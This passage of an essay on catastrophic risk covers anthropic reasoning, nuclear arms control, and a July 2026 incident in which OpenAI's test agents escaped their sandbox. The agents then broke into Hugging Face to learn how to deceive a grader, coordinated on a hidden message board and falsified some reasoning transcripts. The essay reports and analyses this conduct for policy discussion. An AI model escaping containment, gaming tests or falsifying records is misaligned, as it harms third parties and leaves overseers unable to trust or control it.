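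Teruji Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, thinks this is a mistake. He accepts that survivors on a dangerous planet will tend to see few catastrophes in their past. But very few populations survive on dangerous planets, so long survival is itself evidence that a planet is fairly safe. He concludes that the two effects cancel out, so survivors can use the frequency of past catastrophes they observe to estimate their risk.

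The cancellation is easier to see with numbers. Suppose 100,000 dangerous planets each have a one in two chance of an eruption per period, and 100,000 safer planets each have a one in 11 chance. Each eruption again has a 10 per cent chance of sparing life. After 11 periods, life remains on about 140 of the dangerous planets and 39,000 of the safer ones. Of these, about 54 dangerous planets and 3,900 safer ones have had exactly one eruption. Survivors who find one eruption in those 11 periods should therefore be very confident that the true chance is closer to one in 11 than one in two. The 5.5-fold correction would lead almost all of them to the wrong answer.

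Thomas makes the same point with two characters. Jack lives on Earth and could not have existed if an earlier eruption had ended life there. Jill studies Earth's history from Mars, where there is no such danger. She could have found a dead planet, so she can treat Earth's long survival as evidence that deadly eruptions are rare. Jack can draw the same conclusion, because he knows the same facts about Earth and his only extra knowledge, that he is Jack, is not evidence about volcanoes.

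People find the shadow convincing partly because it resembles ordinary sampling errors. Someone who fishes with a net that has six-inch holes learns nothing about how many smaller fish live in the pond. But if an expert had designed the net to catch every fish there, the size of the holes would be evidence that the pond had no small ones. Thomas thinks Jack's existence so late in Earth's history is informative in a similar way.

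The practical difference can be fairly small. In 2005 Max Tegmark and Bostrom estimated how often a physical catastrophe would destroy every planet in a region of space. They used the late date of Earth's formation instead of its survival, to avoid the supposed bias, and found a typical interval of at least 2.5 billion years. Thomas uses survival directly and gets at least 4.5 billion years.

His argument rests on a contested assumption about how people should reason when their own existence depends on chance. Some philosophers think this reasoning should first account for how many people would exist under each possibility. *Against Anthropic Shadow*, an essay Toby Crisford posted two years earlier, also concluded that the simple method is probably fine, though Crisford worried that so many intelligent people disagreed.

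### Does the shadow cover nuclear war?

*Nuclear war anthropics*, a forum discussion, objects that even if the original argument is right, it applies poorly to nuclear weapons, because a nuclear war would probably leave some people alive. A war could destroy much of the United States and the Soviet Union and still spare people elsewhere, who would remember it. If humanity had a 90 per cent chance of surviving a nuclear war (an invented figure), the formula would give a correction of only about 6 per cent for a war with a 50 per cent chance of happening. The correction would be larger if it counted people instead of surviving civilisations, since a war would leave fewer people to look back on it. But the absence of nuclear war since 1945 is still evidence that such a war is not extremely likely in any one year.

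This record is weak evidence, however, because 81 years is a short time. If the chance of a nuclear attack had been 1 per cent in each of those years, the chance of avoiding one throughout would have been 44 per cent. At 5 per cent a year, it would have been less than 2 per cent. The record is therefore strong evidence against a very high risk, but it can't distinguish a safe system from one that will probably fail within a century or so. Luck could reasonably explain 81 years without a nuclear attack even if the anthropic shadow does not exist.

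The close calls are hard to interpret for the same reason. In 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, correctly judged that a warning of American missiles was a false alarm. If ten such incidents had each carried a 50 per cent chance of war, the world would have had less than one chance in 1,000 of getting through them all. Most of them were probably less dangerous than that, perhaps because other people would also have questioned the alarm. This is reassuring about the average close call, but even a 5 per cent chance of nuclear war would be terrifying.

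### Arms control in 2026

Governments eventually cut their arsenals, mostly after 1986, as relations between the superpowers improved and the Soviet Union then broke up. The world now has about 12,000 nuclear warheads. The three agreements of the 1960s are still in force. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has about 190 members, and nine countries have nuclear weapons, fewer than the 15 to 25 that Kennedy feared in 1963. But four of the nine are outside the treaty, including North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

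The limits on the two largest arsenals have not lasted as well. The United States left the treaty restricting missile defences in 2002. In 2019 it left the treaty banning medium-range land-based missiles, after accusing Russia of violating that treaty. New START, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each and let them inspect each other's bases. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of COVID-19 and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023, during its war in Ukraine.

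New START allowed only one extension, which the United States and Russia used in 2021. In September 2025 President Vladimir Putin offered to keep to the main limits for another year if the United States did the same. The treaty expired on February 5, 2026, with no replacement. By then China, which had never accepted such limits, had built up its arsenal to about 600 warheads.

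## The OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, and the political response

Governments have owned every nuclear weapon, but private companies build the most capable AI systems. In July 2026 one of these companies, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, lost control of some models it was testing. Without being told to, the models broke into the computers of Hugging Face, which runs a website where people share AI models and data.

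Nobody was hurt and the damage was small. But the attack is the best test so far of whether people will respond to an AI failure as they did to the Titanic or Three Mile Island, though by early December politicians had had less than five months to respond.

### What the agents did

An AI agent is a program, built on an AI model, that carries out long tasks on its own and uses a computer much as a person would. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack, and had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. Each agent was supposed to work alone on practice problems in a closed environment with no internet access. Some got out, and between July 11 and 13 they took over parts of Hugging Face's systems.

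OpenAI invited two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to study the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had set up. About 700 of them joined the attack.

The agents were trying to pass the test, and some of the problems may have been impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 problems, and 93 per cent of the problems that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. Within hours the agents could produce correct answers without solving the problems, but they expected the marking program to check how they had reached each answer. The METR and Redwood researchers concluded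 that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked so that they could deceive it. OpenAI's version of the program did not check the agents' methods, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

Some agents noted in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task but joined anyway. At least one decided not to take part.

By OpenAI's account, the agents gained administrator-level control of part of Hugging Face's systems, reached some internal data and passwords, and downloaded four private collections of code. They also used accounts on four other online services and later broke into part of OpenAI's own research network. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with the public models and data on its site. The attack was easily survivable because both companies kept operating, most of the evidence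 survived, and OpenAI could still switch the models off.

### The earlier signs

OpenAI missed several warnings in the weeks before the attack, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) recounts. In late May an OpenAI team noticed an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert. On-call staff traced it to a hacking test but advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. On July 4 the agents' activity crashed an internal system, and the next day staff discovered that agents had taken control of it. They made repairs and restarted the tests on July 7, but by the next day the agents were communicating again.

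The managers who dealt with the July crash had not understood that the agents had a message board, or why it mattered, although colleagues had seen signs of it in May. Babcock & Wilcox failed in much the same way after the stuck valve at Davis-Besse. The reactor industry had 18 months between the warning and the accident, while OpenAI had about six weeks. With so little time, even a modest delay in passing a warning between teams could make it useless.

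### What outsiders could find out

Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16, three days after it ended. The company knew that an AI agent system was responsible but not which model was behind it, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI did not know either, and on July 17 it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. After a security alert on July 19, OpenAI's staff discovered the next day that their own agents were responsible, and the company publicly accepted responsibility on July 21, according to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

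OpenAI publicly admitted the attack eight days after it ended, which is quick. China took until 2023 to release some important genetic data from the Wuhan market. But OpenAI probably made the connection faster because Hugging Face had detected the break-in and published an account of it. Many victims would be less able to detect a break-in or less willing to disclose it. A case involving the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, took much longer to come out, with the access happening in June and the government receiving a report of it only in September.

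Nobody knows how many similar incidents there have been. METR has documented 44 cases in which leading companies' agents acted against their users' wishes, escaped from a test or made up results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The count includes only cases that METR heard about.

The Hugging Face attack left an unusually rich record because agents write out much of their reasoning as they work. OpenAI gave the outside researchers about 1,300 transcripts containing this reasoning. The Titanic inquiries had no comparable record of the captain's reasoning. But the agents had tried to falsify the record, and had done so in small ways in about 7 per cent of the transcripts that the researchers evaluated. The record was also far too long for the three researchers to read, so they had to delegate much of the analysis to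 other AI agents, which they describe as "often-unreliable".

OpenAI decided what the inquiry would cover, and excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later break-in to its own network, and its handling of the affair. It could also remove any non-public information from the published version, though Wijk and colleagues say any removal important to their conclusions is noted in the text. They took no payment. They admit they knew that a report could discourage other AI companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this influenced some of their drafting and editing choices, but they stand by their findings.

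They deserve credit for disclosing this, but it is also a good reason not to rely on invitations. The Chemical Safety Board does not need a factory owner's permission to investigate an explosion. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*, the version of the report on the forum LessWrong, wanted the same access that the National Transportation Safety Board gets after a plane crash. METR itself wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and examine their training data.

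The public account of the motive changed as investigators learned more. On July 21 OpenAI (2026) said the models had broken in to obtain the test's solutions. Five weeks later the outside researchers reported that the agents already had a way to produce the answers. Dubach argues in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that such corrections are good if companies date them and explain the change. That seems right, but politicians had already begun to act on the first account.

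By the end of August the causes were clear enough to show that OpenAI needed to isolate its tests better, watch its agents more closely and make sure that warnings reached the right people. It is less clear why the models behaved as they did. OpenAI believes that training had sometimes rewarded elaborate cheating, and that agents trained to cooperate on some tasks had begun to cooperate where they should not. Outsiders have not been able to check this against the training data. As at Three Mile Island, people could fix part of the problem before they fully understood it, but a full explanation matters more here because OpenAI and its competitors are training new models all the time.

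The next investigation may have poorer evidence. Marius Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. He told senators in September that one OpenAI model had already, the year before, produced reasoning that was partly not in English and that people could not fully understand. He said researchers had no reliable way to monitor such a model.

### Pauses and a bill with an early date

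OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot", a term in the AI debate for a limited harm or near miss that could prompt action before a worse one. It locked away the research model that had led the attack and delayed some of its largest training runs. In August it said it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, and in September it announced a further pause after another agent got around limits on its internet access. Its rival Anthropic also suspended some of its riskier training and testing for several weeks. These pauses may have been costly, but they were voluntary, and the companies can decide when to resume.

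On July 23, two days after OpenAI's admission, Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House of Representatives. They cited the attack as a reason for the bill, but its printed text is dated July 13, three days before anyone outside the two companies heard of a break-in. The sponsors already had a proposal ready, and the attack brought it attention, much as the Exxon Valdez spill did for a 14-year-old dispute over oil spills.

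The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large AI companies to keep the technical ability to stop a model, cut off its users or shut it down completely. A company would have to report a serious incident to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days of learning of it. After such an incident, the department's secretary could order the company to take measures up to and including a shutdown. The company would have to preserve the model and its records, and inspectors would verify that it had obeyed. It could appeal, but asking the secretary to reconsider would not suspend the order. Ignoring an order could cost the company up to $20 million a day.

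The power to preserve evidence is especially useful, because so much of the evidence about COVID-19 disappeared. But the bill would keep the companies' non-public reports exempt from freedom of information laws. Congress would receive a report after each order, but the public might not learn much.

It is doubtful whether the bill would have covered the July attack. It defines a serious incident as one that happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the OpenAI agents were taking part in a structured test. The department could answer that a test is no longer structured once the agents leave the controlled environment, and a court might agree. Another reason for doubt is that the bill covers companies that offer their technology to others and earn at least $500 million a year from it, whereas the model that led the attack was internal and OpenAI never meant to release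 it. The sponsors' announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), attributes the attack only to GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model that played a smaller part.

The 15-day reporting limit would not have helped either. OpenAI took a week to notice that its agents were responsible for the attack, then went public a day later. A deadline that starts when a company becomes aware of an incident does not require the company to look harder for one. Congress could close these gaps fairly easily by extending the bill to cover tests and internal models, but only if members compare the bill with what investigators found in August.

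### The other bills in Congress

In April, three months before the attack, Reason's *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* (2026) described a ban on AI companions for children as the AI bill most likely to become law. Congress was already considering rules for advanced models, but they seemed less likely to pass. The table lists the main bills on advanced AI by when work on them became public.

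| Bill | First public version or dated text | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| Senate AI safety bill by John Thune and Amy Klobuchar | November 2023, under revision in 2026 | Require developers to take reasonable steps to prevent harm |
| FRONTIER Act | June 4, 2026, as part of a larger draft | Require outside audits and incident reports, and let the commerce secretary suspend work that poses an imminent catastrophic risk |
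| AI Kill Switch Act | July 13, 2026 | Require a means of shutdown, and let the homeland security secretary order its use |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | September 3, 2026 | Ban AI that could match or overpower humans, and pause advanced development until a new agency exists |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | September 9, 2026 | Have a federal standards agency write guidance on tracking and controlling agents |

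The first three predate public knowledge of the attack. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote the FRONTIER Act. They had released its provisions in a 269-page draft (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*) and later split the draft into 11 bills. By mid-September, none had reached a full House vote.

Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, explicitly referred to Hugging Face when they announced the Stop Rogue AI Act. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), the bill's main provision would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology advise organisations on how to identify agents, verify who built them and monitor what they do. The institute writes standards but has no power to enforce them, so the bill most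 clearly inspired by the attack is also one of the weakest. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is much more ambitious, but its sponsors, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, also had fears about AI that went far beyond one break-in.

### How the Senate talks rose and stalled

The most serious negotiations were in the Senate, between the Democrat Klobuchar and two Republicans, Majority Leader Thune and Ted Cruz, who chairs the commerce committee. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) describes plans that would let the commerce secretary demand proof that a company was taking reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test its models. Negotiators were also considering letting the government ask a federal court to block an unsafe model. The same part of the bill would stop states from enforcing some of their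 own laws.

The talks gained momentum in the second week of September, two months after the attack, prompted by more recent events. An Anthropic researcher resigned and warned that AI could kill everyone. On September 12 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed with him. AI-related shares fell around the world the following Monday. The attack had made such warnings easier to believe, but it was now one of several events senators were responding to.

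President Trump responded the same day, Monday, September 14. He called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax", and suggested that he would not sign a bill because the government already had enough power over technology companies. House Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress should not rush. The House was about to recess until after the November elections.

*Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) described the window for passing anything before the elections as "essentially shut" by September 16. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, still planned to ask for unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, for a kill switch that companies would control themselves. He thought broader legislation was impossible before the elections and unlikely in the weeks after them. Opponents blocked a bill to create an AI safety board.

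*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that Cruz and Klobuchar confirmed on September 29 that their talks had reached a standstill, still without an agreed bill. That day, Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. The companies promised internal controls and outside auditors, but no court can enforce the promise. INPO also began as a voluntary body, but the NRC backed it, and the White House accord has no equivalent regulator.

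### The hearing on September 30

The next day, almost 11 weeks after Hugging Face reported the break-in, a Senate homeland security subcommittee held a hearing on rogue AI agents. Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declined an invitation to testify. By comparison, the Senate opened its Titanic inquiry within four days of the sinking and heard evidence from the chairman of the shipping company.

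METR's president, Chris Painter, described how the agents tried to cheat and to hide it. Hobbhahn told the senators that recent incidents "are our warning shots", and that people might be less lucky next time. Another witness described an attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, in which a human attacker used an AI system to find a way in. The attack failed because the utility had replaced its default passwords. Unlike in the Hugging Face attack, a person had chosen the target, but basic security is useful against both kinds of attack.

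The subcommittee's chairman, the Missouri Republican Josh Hawley, wanted companies to pay for any damage their agents cause. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, agreed that existing law might make them liable, but expected years of confusing court cases without a clearer statute. The day before, a legal group, LASST, had sued OpenAI in California under the state's law on unauthorised computer access. The group wants a court order to prevent further break-ins and is not asking for damages. OpenAI says the case has no merit.

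Senators disagreed most about China. Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, and Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, worried that China would keep going if the United States slowed down. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, doubted that a government that censors the internet so heavily would let AI agents run loose. His point applies well to agents that escape control, but less well to powerful models that do what the government wants, the kind many American officials fear. Congress did not face this problem after Bhopal, because no rival country stood to gain from safer American chemical plants.

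### The elections and the new caucus

On November 3 Democrats won majorities in both chambers of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the margins at 259 to 173 or more in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. In one exit poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

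The poll is weaker evidence about AI safety than it looks because it combined that subject with data centres, which many people dislike for their effect on electricity bills, water or the landscape. Voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, but these restrictions would do little to stop an agent from breaking into someone's computers.

In November, House members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which already has more than two dozen members. Moran, the co-sponsor of the Kill Switch Act, is one of its three leaders. When an AI system fails, the caucus plans to use its contacts in companies, government and the intelligence agencies to work out the cause and advise Congress. This is a modest attempt at what Wiener calls preparing to learn from a crisis. But a caucus cannot force anyone to hand over records, so it will depend on the goodwill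 of the companies it is asking about.

Trahan has been rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte. Her new version would require more incident reports, as well as outside audits when companies use AI to build better AI. Any bill that does not pass by early January must start again in the new Congress. There it would need either Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each chamber to override his veto. If every member voted, an override would take at least 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate, as well as every Democrat.

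In early December, the AI measure with the best chance of passing was a proposal for export restrictions, which did not address the attack. After a scandal over Nvidia's sales of AI chips to China, leaders of both parties in the House supported adding the restrictions to the annual defence bill.

### State laws before and after the attack

States acted before Congress did, and mostly before the attack. California's governor signed a safety law for the most advanced models in September 2025, and New York's signed a similar one that December, to take effect in January 2027. Illinois also has such a law, and its drafting was probably complete before July 2026, since the state's legislature normally finishes its regular session at the end of May. Two other California laws, on training data and on labelling AI-generated content, date from 2024.

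None of these can count as a response to the Hugging Face attack, but they do give some reason for optimism, because they show that legislators sometimes regulate a technology without waiting for a disaster. Most state legislatures meet early in the year, so the first state laws written with the attack in mind will probably appear in 2027. Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November, and many of their candidates had promised to act on data centres and digital surveillance.

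Congress could also undo some of the state laws. The draft that the FRONTIER Act came from would have overridden state rules on how companies build AI models. That override would have lasted three years unless Congress renewed it. Trahan's rewritten bill would override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one. The attack's effect on safety therefore depends partly on which version becomes law, since a weak federal law that cancelled three stronger state laws could leave people less protected than before.

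### Has the usual sequence begun?

An adaptive optimist can point out that much of the response resembles what followed earlier disasters. The attack attracted attention, investigators found much of the cause, sponsors brought out bills they had already written, and voters elected a Congress more interested in passing them. It is also normal to have no new law after five months. Congress took 22 months to pass its first law in response to Bhopal, and 22 months to pass Dodd-Frank after Lehman Brothers failed.

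The early response to older disasters often came from agencies that already had power over the industry, such as the Steamboat Inspection Service in 1912 and the NRC in 1979. No federal agency has similar authority over AI models. The Kill Switch Act's sponsors say the Commerce Department had to use an export law when it wanted to shut down two Anthropic models with advanced hacking abilities. Congress has to create a regulator's powers first, so a new statute matters much more now than it did in 1912 or 1979.

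A more pessimistic reading is that the attack was too mild to produce a law. It killed nobody, and Hugging Face lost little that the public would notice. Three Mile Island killed nobody either, but about 140,000 people left their homes. The Senate talks also gained momentum after the resignation and the executives' warnings in September, not after OpenAI's admission in July, which supports this reading.

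The mildness of the attack explains at most part of what followed. The House went home in mid-September for the elections, and Trump opposed new rules for reasons that a more harmful attack might not have changed. Several senators also thought American restrictions would help China. These obstacles could have delayed a law even if the agents had shut down a hospital.

It is too early to choose between the two readings from federal law alone. If Congress has passed nothing by the middle of 2028, it will have moved more slowly than it did after Bhopal or Lehman Brothers, and the pessimists will have a much stronger case. A law before then would not settle the matter either, because another serious incident may happen first. If a worse attack leads to the law, Hugging Face will look less like Three Mile Island and more like Davis-Besse, an earlier warning that did not lead to reform.

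## Does optimism about AI depend on a first failure that can be survived?

The attack on Hugging Face was the kind of failure that adaptive optimists expect from AI. It did little damage, investigators worked out most of what had happened, and politicians had time to respond. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, have made the fullest argument that later failures will be survivable too. *AI as Normal Technology*, their essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, compares AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades while people stayed in control.

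Narayanan and Kapoor's optimism does depend on serious failures being survivable, at least until institutions have learned enough to prevent worse ones. They argue that failures will be survivable because organisations will not give AI enough power to do irrecoverable harm. The history of lifeboats and bank capital can't settle that claim, because the claim is about what AI will be able to do, and most of the history is about how governments respond after a disaster.

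### Why they expect failures to stay small

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish inventing AI methods from the slower work of turning them into products and getting people to use them. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, became better at chess than any human by playing against itself for a few hours. Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop. Better software lets them drive in more places, where they collect the data for still better software. But the process took more than two decades, because companies could not learn by letting thousands of bad cars crash.

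They expect organisations to try a system on unimportant tasks before trusting it with important ones. Suppose someone tells a robot to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible, and it ignores traffic laws or steals the paperclips. Its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone let it run a factory.

If something goes wrong anyway, regulators can step in. In the Flash Crash of May 6, 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. Automated trading probably played a part. By June the Securities and Exchange Commission had approved new trading halts for individual shares, more than three months before officials published their full report on the causes.

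Careless companies also suffer from accidents, at least when people can see who caused them. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and Uber sold its self-driving unit two years later. California suspended the permits of Cruise, a robotaxi company, in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. General Motors, which owned Cruise, gave up on the robotaxi business the next year. Waymo, which had a more cautious reputation, is now well ahead. Narayanan and Kapoor think its caution is part of the reason.

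Narayanan and Kapoor contrast this with social media, whose recommendation algorithms are also a kind of AI. People blame the algorithms for many social ills, but researchers still disagree about how much harm they do, and regulators have been slow to act. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to be like transport and others to be like social media. This is a large concession, because a society can survive harms like those blamed on social media for many years without learning much from them. For this reason, they want governments to collect evidence early.

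One of their own examples shows how a serious fault can get through testing. The hospital software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in tests it was partly detecting diagnoses doctors had already made. The tool looked accurate in Epic's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Outside researchers found the problem, as an optimist would hope, but only after hospitals had started using the tool on patients.

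In *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), the writer Scott Alexander and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reply to the essay that people already use AI for important work without waiting for their institutions, as doctors do when they consult chatbots. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that trying a tool is different from depending on it. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5 per cent of working hours. Those figures are more than two years old, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves call the speed of adoption a key thing to watch.

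The Hugging Face attack is a harder case for them. They expect AI's risks to come mainly from its use in the world rather than its development, but nobody outside OpenAI had adopted the model that led the attack. An optimist could reply that the test served its purpose by revealing dangerous behaviour while the model was still weak enough for Hugging Face to detect it and for OpenAI to switch it off. But the agents got out of the test, so it was no longer low-stakes.

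### Where recovery is an assumption

Narayanan and Kapoor normally expect a careless company to lose money and perhaps go out of business, but they acknowledge that their optimism could fail if the company were so powerful that "it might take down civilization with it". They imagine an AI agent that controls almost every consumer device and destroys a catastrophic amount of data. They regard so much power in one company as a bigger problem than AI accidents, and they want to spread control of AI more widely.

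Decentralisation is a good defence against the failure of one company, but it helps less when unconnected firms all make the same mistake, as many did before 2008. Narayanan and Kapoor recognise part of this danger when they point out that a fault in one model could affect every product built on it, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Using several competing models would help, but models trained in similar ways may have similar faults.

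Their broader answer is resilience, but a society that is resilient to one shock can be helpless against another. The American financial system survived the 2008 crisis because the Fed and the Treasury did not depend on the banks they were rescuing. If the police, the power companies and the government's computer security teams all relied on a few AI models, there might be nobody independent of those models to rescue them.

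The essay also leaves out military AI, which its authors think needs a separate analysis because so much of it is secret. The omission is reasonable given how much the essay already covers, but it means the essay's reassurance does not extend to weapons and command systems, where failures would be among the hardest to reverse.

The most important assumption concerns misalignment, in which an AI system acts against the intentions of its makers or users. In a famous thought experiment, a very powerful AI with the goal of making paperclips takes over the world's resources, including those people need to live, to make more paperclips. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could show this.

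They compare it to the asteroid 2024 YR4. In early 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements soon ruled out an impact. They argue that the risk of nuclear war is different because it depends on how the future unfolds, and no measurement now could show that it is zero.

The asteroid comparison is helpful, but looking at an asteroid doesn't make it more likely to hit the Earth, whereas researchers may have to build more capable AI to find out how it behaves. They could also show that one model is safe and still know little about its successor. Alexander and his colleagues therefore object to setting a risk aside until better evidence arrives. Narayanan and Kapoor do want more research, and they want governments to be ready to change course. The two sides disagree mostly about how much to give up in the meantime for a risk that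 may not exist.

In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in the magazine Asterisk in late 2025, Narayanan, Kapoor and members of the AI Futures Project later agreed that AI will be a normal technology until it becomes much more capable. They also agreed that "strong AGI", roughly an AI that can do nearly everything a person can, would not be normal if companies built and deployed it in the near future. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that this will happen, so their optimism about recovery depends partly on their forecast of how fast AI will improve.

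### The case against trial and error

Nick Bostrom made the general argument against waiting for a first failure in *Existential Risks* (2002). He defined an existential risk as one that could destroy intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically limit its potential. People developed their habits and institutions for managing danger by living through wars, epidemics and accidents. These disasters, among which Bostrom lists Bhopal and Chernobyl, were terrible for the people involved, but humanity could carry on and do better next time. Nobody can do that after an existential catastrophe, so he thought people would have to foresee such dangers and act in advance, sometimes at considerable cost.

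Jonathan Wiener explained why governments might fail to do this in *The Tragedy of the Uncommons* (2016). In the "tragedy of the commons", people overuse something they share, such as a fishery, but they can see the fish disappearing and may learn over time to cooperate. Rare catastrophes give them no such experience. People judge a danger partly by how easily they can remember examples, so they neglect one that has never happened. They also find it hard to feel much more about a billion deaths than about a million. Lawsuits are also a weak deterrent for companies if the disaster would destroy the courts.

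Wiener concludes that the best argument for precaution is less uncertainty itself than people's inability to learn from experience. This helps to answer an optimist who points out that people were uncertain about electricity too. Electrical accidents happened often enough to teach people what to fix. But Wiener also warns that a precaution against one catastrophe can make another more likely. Narayanan and Kapoor object to limiting powerful AI to a few companies for the same reason. They think it would weaken the people defending against attacks and leave everyone exposed to a mistake by one of those companies.

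Eliezer Yudkowsky applied the argument to AI most directly in *AGI Ruin* (2022). He wrote that researchers must succeed on the "first critical try", the first time they run an AI that would be capable of killing everyone if it had the wrong goals. Until then they can make mistakes and start again. He thought researchers could probably solve the problem with several decades and unlimited attempts. But their methods will have worked only on weaker systems, and might fail for the first time on a system that nobody can stop.

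Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who used to work at OpenAI, agreed that there may be a critical try but thought Yudkowsky had conflated two claims. He argued that even if nobody can recover from the final failure, researchers can learn a great deal from earlier ones. They can deliberately produce deception in a weaker model, for example, and see which methods detect it.

The physicists at the Trinity test would also have had no second chance if they had been wrong about igniting the atmosphere, and they allowed for mistakes by overstating the danger in their calculations. AI researchers can't yet do a comparable calculation, because no one understands what happens inside a large AI model nearly as well as those physicists understood how air loses heat.

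Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that there will be a critical try. They expect AI to improve gradually and defenders to have AI tools too, so a dangerous system would face people with nearly equal abilities. They also think there are few important tasks at which AI will far outperform people who use AI. They predict that AI will not be much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Researchers can test this prediction before any disaster, and if it is wrong, keeping people in charge of AI will be a weaker safeguard than their essay suggests.

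Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree mainly about how much the last safe system will resemble the first dangerous one. Researchers can learn most of what they need from survivable failures if the two systems are similar, but if an AI behaves differently once it can overpower humans, they could study hundreds of failures and still be unprepared.

### Can engineers diagnose a failed AI?

Even a survivable failure is of limited use if nobody can explain it. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare this problem to the Apollo 1 fire in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. On January 27, 1967, three astronauts died when their cabin caught fire during a launch rehearsal. NASA's engineers understood every part of the spacecraft, and they found that the fire had probably started in worn wiring near a leaking coolant pipe. Pure oxygen and flammable materials had made the fire worse,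 and the astronauts could not open the hatch in time. NASA then redesigned the spacecraft, and six of its seven attempts to land people on the moon succeeded.

AI companies train a model on huge amounts of data rather than designing it part by part, and nobody can fully explain how the result works. Yudkowsky and Soares say that when a model misbehaves, its developer usually retrains it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding the cause. In August 2025 chatbots were still flattering users and agreeing with their delusions, months after news reports had linked this to cases of psychosis and suicide. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the developers to alchemists who watched their colleagues go mad without knowing that mercury poisoning was the cause.

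The Apollo example supports them less than it seems to. NASA's review board never established exactly what started the fire, but engineers still made the spacecraft safer by removing flammable materials, fitting a quick-opening hatch and using less oxygen in the cabin on the launch pad. The people who wrote the lifeboat rules and the early reforms after Three Mile Island also lacked a complete explanation. A company can similarly take away an agent's passwords and internet access without knowing why it tried to escape. Narayanan and Kapoor favour defences of this kind, such as the computer security rule that a program should have only the access it needs for its task.

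The investigation of the Hugging Face attack also suggests that people can diagnose an AI failure better than Yudkowsky and Soares expected, even without a full explanation of how training produced the behaviour.

But unlike a fire, an AI agent might search for a gap in whatever restrictions people add after its last escape, so a remedy that ignores the cause could fail much sooner than NASA's did. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that defenders also have advantages, because they can examine a model's internal workings and add several layers of protection. That is true as long as defenders can understand what they find, so Hobbhahn's account of a model whose written reasoning people could not fully understand is worrying.

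### Would people recognise a warning?

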